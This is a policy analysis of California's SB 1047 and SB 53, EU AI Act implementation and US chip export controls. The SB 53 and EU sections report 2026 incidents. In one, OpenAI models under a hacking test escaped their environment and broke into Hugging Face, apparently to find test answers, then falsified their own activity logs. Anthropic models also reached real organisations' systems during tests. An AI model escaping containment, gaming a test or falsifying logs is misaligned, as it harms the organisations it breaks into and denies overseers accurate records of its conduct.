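California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI can still rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but it must keep a framework in place. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A state official said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

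### The bill Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm or imminent danger would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so at least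 $10 million for a newly trained model.

Supporters thought the dangers were serious enough to act on before anyone had seen them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of risks as severe as losing control of autonomous systems. Opponents thought such risks were remote. Eight of California's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. Some opponents also warned that AI companies would leave the state. Wiener rejected that claim in a reply to OpenAI, which Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* summarises.

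The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. His opposition outweighed the bill's other advantages, just as the president's position mattered more than money in federal lobbying.

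### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom then set up a working group of experts, which in June 2025 recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government would check their claims. In July Wiener expanded SB 53, which had covered only whistleblowers and public computing, to follow these recommendations. He said the expanded bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

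Legislators weakened the new version before passing it. The middle column below shows the bill with the changes proposed in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that July.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No rule |
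| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | No revenue test | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
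| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 53 still created several new duties. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. About every three months, they must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and lets the attorney general fine a large developer that breaks its own framework (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

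According to the committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators made the cuts to address opponents' concerns. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told legislators that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and other stakeholders. He also predicted that SB 53 would be the first law to hold companies to their safety promises. The sponsors probably had little choice about the amendments, since Newsom had already shown he would veto a bill he disliked.

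The cuts made the law cheap to break. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined. Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late change to who counts as a whistleblower. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job must now rely on California's general whistleblower law.

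### Why the incident fell outside the law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of which it had already released. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. The Assembly committee's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, dates the activity to 9–13 July. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

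SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two months before the law passed, the definition was considerably broader.

| Kind of incident | Reportable under the July 2025 bill | Reportable under the law | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission | Always | If it causes death or injury | The models were looking for test answers, and there were no reports of injuries |
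| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | Yes, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Yes, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Far too little harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | If it causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
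| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, outside tests designed to elicit deception | Only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The conduct in the incident fit the second category, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the incident caused far too little damage to qualify, and a fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold.

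The state's conclusion is weakest on deception. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts this behaviour only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local's description of the law implies a broader exemption for anything that happens during an evaluation. It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Models that can escape a test, hide what they did and break into a well-defended company seem to be evidence of such a risk, although a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is very different from killing 50 people. When Snow testified, the investigators had not yet published their findings, which came out in late August. The attorney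 general has opened an investigation of the hack and could reach a different conclusion.

Under the July 2025 version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident. The deception category had no condition about catastrophic risk, and the loss-of-control category included financial damage, which Hugging Face presumably suffered in investigating and repairing its systems. The committee's September analysis describes the relevant amendment as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

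That amendment undermined what supporters expected from the reports. In July 2025, Wiener's announcement had listed "loss of model control" as an example of something companies would have to report. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained that governments need to hear about incidents so they can step in before events become catastrophic. Yet three of the four categories now apply only after serious harm, so the law does not require companies to report most near misses, the incidents a regulator could learn from with the least harm.

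An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is reasonable, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one, but a somewhat broader definition would hardly have caused that problem. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to its representative's testimony in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). SB 53 did not cover those cases either, or similar ones at Meta.

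The public might have learned less from a mandatory report than from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. Incident reports go to OES, are exempt from public records requests, and reach the public only as anonymised totals in a yearly summary that starts in 2027. A mandatory report would mainly have helped officials, who could have learned of the incident without relying on OpenAI to volunteer it.

### Whether SB 1047 would have done better

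Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the law could be triggered in several ways. On reporting, the bill's text mostly supports him. It defined a safety incident as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways, and two of these fit closely: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither requires anyone to be hurt, and the reporting duty had no exemption for tests. OpenAI could have argued that the hack revealed an existing danger and did not increase it. That argument seems unlikely to have succeeded, because accepting it would have exempted most near misses from reporting.

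It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and further measures against such losses of control. But OpenAI was evaluating its models, and the bill exempted use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation" from both its ban on unreasonably dangerous models and its requirement to assess a model's risks before using it. The attorney general might have argued that this evaluation was unreasonable, because OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' usual safety restrictions. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but this would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion in time, and it went on for days before Hugging Face detected it.

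The duties that applied before training are more promising. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and an auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked its compliance every year. An audit in early 2026 might have found the weakness in the test environment, though auditors can easily miss a flaw that the developer doesn't know about. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had met SB 1047's definition, the attorney general should have received a report about two months before the Hugging Face hack.

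Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the incident would have met the definition. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, and OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity. SB 1047's auditors would have had broader access, but they would have used it to check compliance over a year rather than to investigate a particular incident.

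A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. For published safety plans and incident reports, the delay was closer to one year, because Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The delay for audits is already longer, since California still doesn't require them.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security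 and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the hack but would exclude a model that deceived OpenAI without reaching anyone else's systems.

Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the chief executive Darren Kimura pointed out that OpenAI could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than some rivals. OpenAI was also already monitoring Astra, so a duty to monitor would have cost it less than it would have cost a company starting from nothing. But its main rivals are among the richest companies in the world, and legislators could protect smaller ones by keeping the $500 million threshold. The proposal would also close a gap, whatever OpenAI's motives.

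The request had little chance in 2026 because it came ten days before California's legislative session ended (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, 2026). Legislators had also been considering a more ambitious bill, which would create a state commission on AI safety standards. The Senate had passed it 31 to 7 before an Assembly committee heard it in July (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

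### What supporters achieved

Much of SB 53 codifies the major companies' existing practices, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, so the duty to publish a safety framework probably changed little for them at first. It matters more for companies that had published little, and for any company that might later want to abandon its framework. But a developer can still weaken its framework whenever it likes if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law does not prevent changes like those Anthropic made in February 2026.

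The law may have given OpenAI one more reason to restrict work on Astra in August 2026, because breaking its own framework would have been illegal. The fine was too small to matter much, but a public lawsuit soon after the hack would have been a greater threat.

It is not yet clear whether the law will hold companies to their promises, as Billen predicted. In September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 with its latest releases, because it had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law lets the attorney general go to court over what would otherwise be only a broken promise. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying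 with SB 53. Outsiders also had difficulty judging compliance with New York City's hiring law.

SB 53's influence on other states is its clearest success. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, despite federal opposition to state AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's and added its own requirements. Similar bills have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should publish their safety frameworks.

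In New York, though, California's example probably made the law weaker. In June 2025, three months before SB 53, the state's legislature passed a version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", whose law has no such ban. Without SB 53 as a model, Hochul might have accepted a stricter law or vetoed the bill.

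Much of SB 53 still depends on how officials carry it out. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists decisions California has yet to settle, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that automates AI research. California therefore has only some of what it needs to verify what companies tell it. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group that proposed this approach and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is partly a self-assessment. That makes its admission that the state may be getting too little information about incidents more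 credible.

### How the opponents' predictions turned out

Incidents in 2026, less than two years after the veto, disproved the claim that losing control of AI was science fiction. Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that models would soon act dangerously outside their developers' control. But SB 1047 was aimed at mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and the 2026 incidents caused far less harm. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the 2024 letter, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation, but more than two years after the letter, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

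AI developers have not left California in any obvious way. The background paper for the August 2026 hearing described the state as home to many of the world's leading AI developers, and Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the hearing, spoke of major AI companies "located right here in California". This is only weak evidence against the prediction that developers would leave, because the prediction was about SB 1047, which never took effect, and SB 53 requires far less. There was also reason to doubt the prediction in 2024, because SB 1047's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company was based, so moving its headquarters would not obviously have freed it from the law.

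Another worry was that states would create a patchwork of conflicting rules. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that this is happening and describes rules for frontier models as spreading from state to state. They have spread, but the resulting frontier safety laws are fairly similar so far, and KPMG suggests that they could become a national standard in practice. Patchworks are easier to find in other areas of AI policy, such as pricing algorithms. One could still develop in frontier safety if more states add their own requirements, as Illinois did.

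## The European Union's AI Act between adoption and enforcement

The European Union's AI Act has a much wider scope than California's laws and allows far larger fines. It covers everything from software that screens job applicants to frontier models. In July 2026, days before its rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing were due to apply, EU legislators postponed them by 16 months. They did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to people worried about severe harm from AI.

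### What backers and critics expected

EU governments gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024. Their announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Council gives final green light to the first worldwide rules on AI*, said the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation". Belgium's digital secretary, Mathieu Michel, said the Act would also help AI "flourish and boost European innovation", according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Belgium's deputy prime minister, Petra De Sutter, went further in JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024), saying the law "ensures" safe AI. None of these statements included a probability or a deadline.

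Many governments passed data protection laws similar to the EU's after it took effect in 2018, which gave backers of the AI Act a precedent for expecting other countries to follow. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence the "Brussels effect". It can happen when governments copy EU law or when companies follow EU rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more.

Critics predicted high costs. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the underlying cost figures replied that the estimate was far too high, partly because it assumed that companies had no relevant quality controls in place. In June 2023 more than 150 executives from companies such as Airbus, Siemens and Renault warned in an open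 letter that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw.

Nobody can test the cost estimates properly yet, because the most expensive rules have not yet applied. Critics were at least right that compliance would be harder than legislators expected. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges that the burden had been "heavier than expected" but attributes this to late preparation, not to the requirements themselves.

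### Rules that depend on technical standards

The Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, must manage the tool's risks, train it on suitable data, let people oversee it and make it accurate enough, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate that is. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through committees that include many industry experts.

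The Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard, and the committees draft it. If the standard is satisfactory, the Commission lists it in the EU's official journal. Regulators then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement. A company can instead demonstrate compliance in its own way, but a regulator may later disagree.

The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. By March 2026, seven months after their own deadline, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Governments had also been slow to approve the bodies that check some systems before sale.

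These dependencies should have lowered expectations in 2024. Even if the standards and the national authorities each had a 70% chance of being ready on time, the original timetable would have had only about a 49% chance of being met if the two were independent, and at most a 70% chance if they were not.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. It cited missing standards and delays in setting up authorities, and wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead.

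Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had hoped to finish the amendments to the AI Act in late April 2026 but disagreed about products that EU safety laws already cover. They reached a political deal early on 7 May. The European Parliament (2026) approved the deal on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). The whole process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

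| Rules | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on sexual deepfake tools | None | 2 December 2026 |
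| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay will let some AI systems avoid the high-risk requirements permanently. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these requirements do not apply to a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

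Legislators also weakened some requirements. AI in machinery now mostly has to meet the EU's machinery rules instead of the Act's. Fewer product features count as safety components, and companies with up to 749 employees can qualify for concessions that previously went only to smaller firms. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to support them in learning about it.

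The same package added a ban on AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools designed for this purpose, and general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of its mandate (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*).

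### Repair or retreat

The official explanation for the delay is that the timetable had become unworkable, and there is good evidence for this. The standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. In November 2026, the Commission was still asking for comments on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the closing date for comments as 15 January 2027, more than five months after those users would have had to start making the assessments under the original timetable. Orrick's lawyers, who advise companies on the Act, also say problems with the standards helped cause the delay.

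Other people see the delay as a concession to industry and the United States. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be "no pause". In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In November the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission was considering a pause after pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. The standards were already overdue when Regnier ruled out a pause, so their lateness alone can't explain why the Commission had changed its mind by November.

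Legislators had an alternative to delay, because the Act allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies missed their deadline. Doing this well would have taken time and expertise, but the option makes the delay look more like a choice. Arba Kokalari, who led the Parliament's negotiations with McNamara, also described the deal as more than a technical repair, saying that pausing the high-risk requirements and promoting innovation would help Europe become "an AI continent".

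The legislators' choices suggest that US pressure was not decisive. If it had been, the rules for general-purpose models should have been among the first to go, because American companies develop most of the leading ones. Those rules stayed on schedule, although the companies that asked for a pause in July 2025 had wanted it to cover them too. Legislators also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over systems built on such models, and allowed existing systems two months less to add machine-readable marks than the Commission had proposed. The clearest concession, on machinery, helped European manufacturers.

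Late standards probably made some delay hard to avoid, and pressure, mainly from European industry, probably helped determine what else went into the package. The companies would have had a much weaker case if the standards had arrived on time. Opponents of a law may therefore gain as much from slow implementation as from lobbying against its text.

### The rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, was among the groups that lobbied for such rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the most capable models with self-regulation, but the final Act kept the binding rules.

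The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines cover models that took more than 10^23 computing operations to train and can generate language. Their developers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone any of these duties.

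Standards for general-purpose models don't exist yet either, but the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice in their place. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign it must show compliance another way. The Code allowed the EU to keep its timetable for general-purpose models when the high-risk rules fell behind.

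*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The main frontier developers other than Meta have therefore accepted the chapter that most concerns catastrophic risk.

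During the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that many developers had published only a cursory version of the required training data summary, or none at all.

### First use of the enforcement powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53.

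The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined for ignoring that one too.

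By then the Commission was also dealing with the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that developers needed to get their models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

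The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

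The Act may have a gap like California's. It exempts research, and the models escaped while the companies were testing them, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. That argument seems stronger in OpenAI's case, because one of the two models in the Hugging Face hack was already on the market.

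The reporting duty seems to have worked somewhat better than California's, since Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the original law, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

The AI Office may struggle to check what companies tell it. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argued that such a small office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". In November an open letter from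 three other groups, backed by researchers including Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

Foreign pressure could still affect enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would show whether the Commission is willing to risk such retaliation over AI safety.

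### Whether other countries copied the Act

Some countries have passed similar laws since 2024, but few have gone as far as the EU. The most important example is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It imposes extra duties for "high-impact" uses, which overlap considerably with the EU's high-risk list, but it does not ban any uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed laws in late 2025 that classify AI systems by risk, and Kazakhstan's also bans some practices that the EU bans, such as social scoring.

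The prediction has been less accurate elsewhere. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI and contains no penalties. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not approved it a year later. Neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, has passed a comparable national law, although several US states have adopted similar duties for frontier models.

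The prediction of a "global standard" was therefore partly right if the term means that several countries borrow the idea of classifying AI by risk, but it has been wrong so far if the term means that the leading AI powers adopt binding rules like the EU's. The similar laws are also imperfect evidence of the Act's influence, because governments could have reached the idea independently.

The Act may have more influence abroad through companies. Developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so a safety test run to satisfy the EU also covers users elsewhere. However, most of the large developers that signed the Code already had safety frameworks, and nobody has measured how much the Code changed those frameworks.

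EU officials are seeking a global AI agreement rather than relying on other countries to copy the Act. They renewed their push in November 2026, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the US midterms would make an agreement more likely. Virkkunen said that they were pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

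## US export controls on AI chips

American companies design the best AI chips, so the United States can affect AI abroad more directly than the European Union, which has to persuade other governments to adopt its rules. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most powerful chips and to the tools for designing and making them. Supporters expected China to get fewer good chips and so have less computing capacity, which would leave its AI models behind American ones. That would not necessarily make the world safer, and officials did not give safety as their reason for the controls.

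Gregory Allen explained the rules that month in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. Exporters now needed a licence for any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials planned to refuse nearly every application. The second condition exempted gaming chips, which usually work alone, but covered the chips that companies link by the thousand to train large models. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, got around this condition by making a version with slower connections, the H800, which it could sell to China until the government tightened the rules in October 2023.

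### What each side predicted

Allen expected "a devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips. He thought the performance gap would grow, because the government planned to keep its thresholds fixed while chips elsewhere improved. Critics had argued that a ban on chip sales would help China in the long run by giving Nvidia's customers to Chinese designers. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, which left Chinese designers too few customers to catch up. Allen accepted this reasoning but replied that the controls on manufacturing equipment would stop Chinese factories from making competitive chips.

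Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sided with the critics. If China could not buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves", he said in an interview reported by Gordon (2023). Semafor reported that in May 2025 he called the controls a failure and argued that they had motivated Chinese companies to develop faster and brought them more state support. Huang had a commercial interest in the issue, since the controls had shut Nvidia out of what he described to investors as a $50 billion market.

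Members of the AI safety movement were unsure from the start what the controls would do. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) could not tell whether they would slow Chinese AI by years or decades, or whether they would make war more likely. One commenter predicted a delay of a few years, but thought the United States would lose the chance to use chips as leverage for safety standards. Another feared that China would conclude it was in an arms race and invest more.

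Amodei made the most specific predictions in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks before, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had since released models close to the American frontier. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to make. He wrote that several American companies would "definitely" have that many, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them too. With such controls, the United States and its allies would be the only countries with such AI, at least for a time. Amodei also had a commercial interest, opposite to Nvidia's, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

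None of these people attached a percentage to a prediction, so we can only compare what they expected with what happened at each step.

### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

China did build its own chips, as Huang said it would, but they fall far short of replacing the ones it can't buy. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 output to have the same total processing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to have the same as 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, with an uncertainty range that goes no higher than 6%.

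Even that output depended heavily on foreign parts. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also supplies Nvidia, and memory from South Korea. About a third of the chips in Epoch's estimate for 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out this year, and if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

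Huang has continued to describe China as well supplied, telling Fox Business that it has "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was exporting its technology around the world (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). But Huawei has since shelved overseas sales of its AI chips because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That shortage is inconsistent with Huang's claim that China has enough chips.

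Allen's "devastating blow" was also an exaggeration. He wrote that the government was trying to put a 14-nanometre production line at SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, out of business. SMIC now mass-produces chips with a more advanced 7-nanometre process. It is still behind the frontier, since its process fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting.

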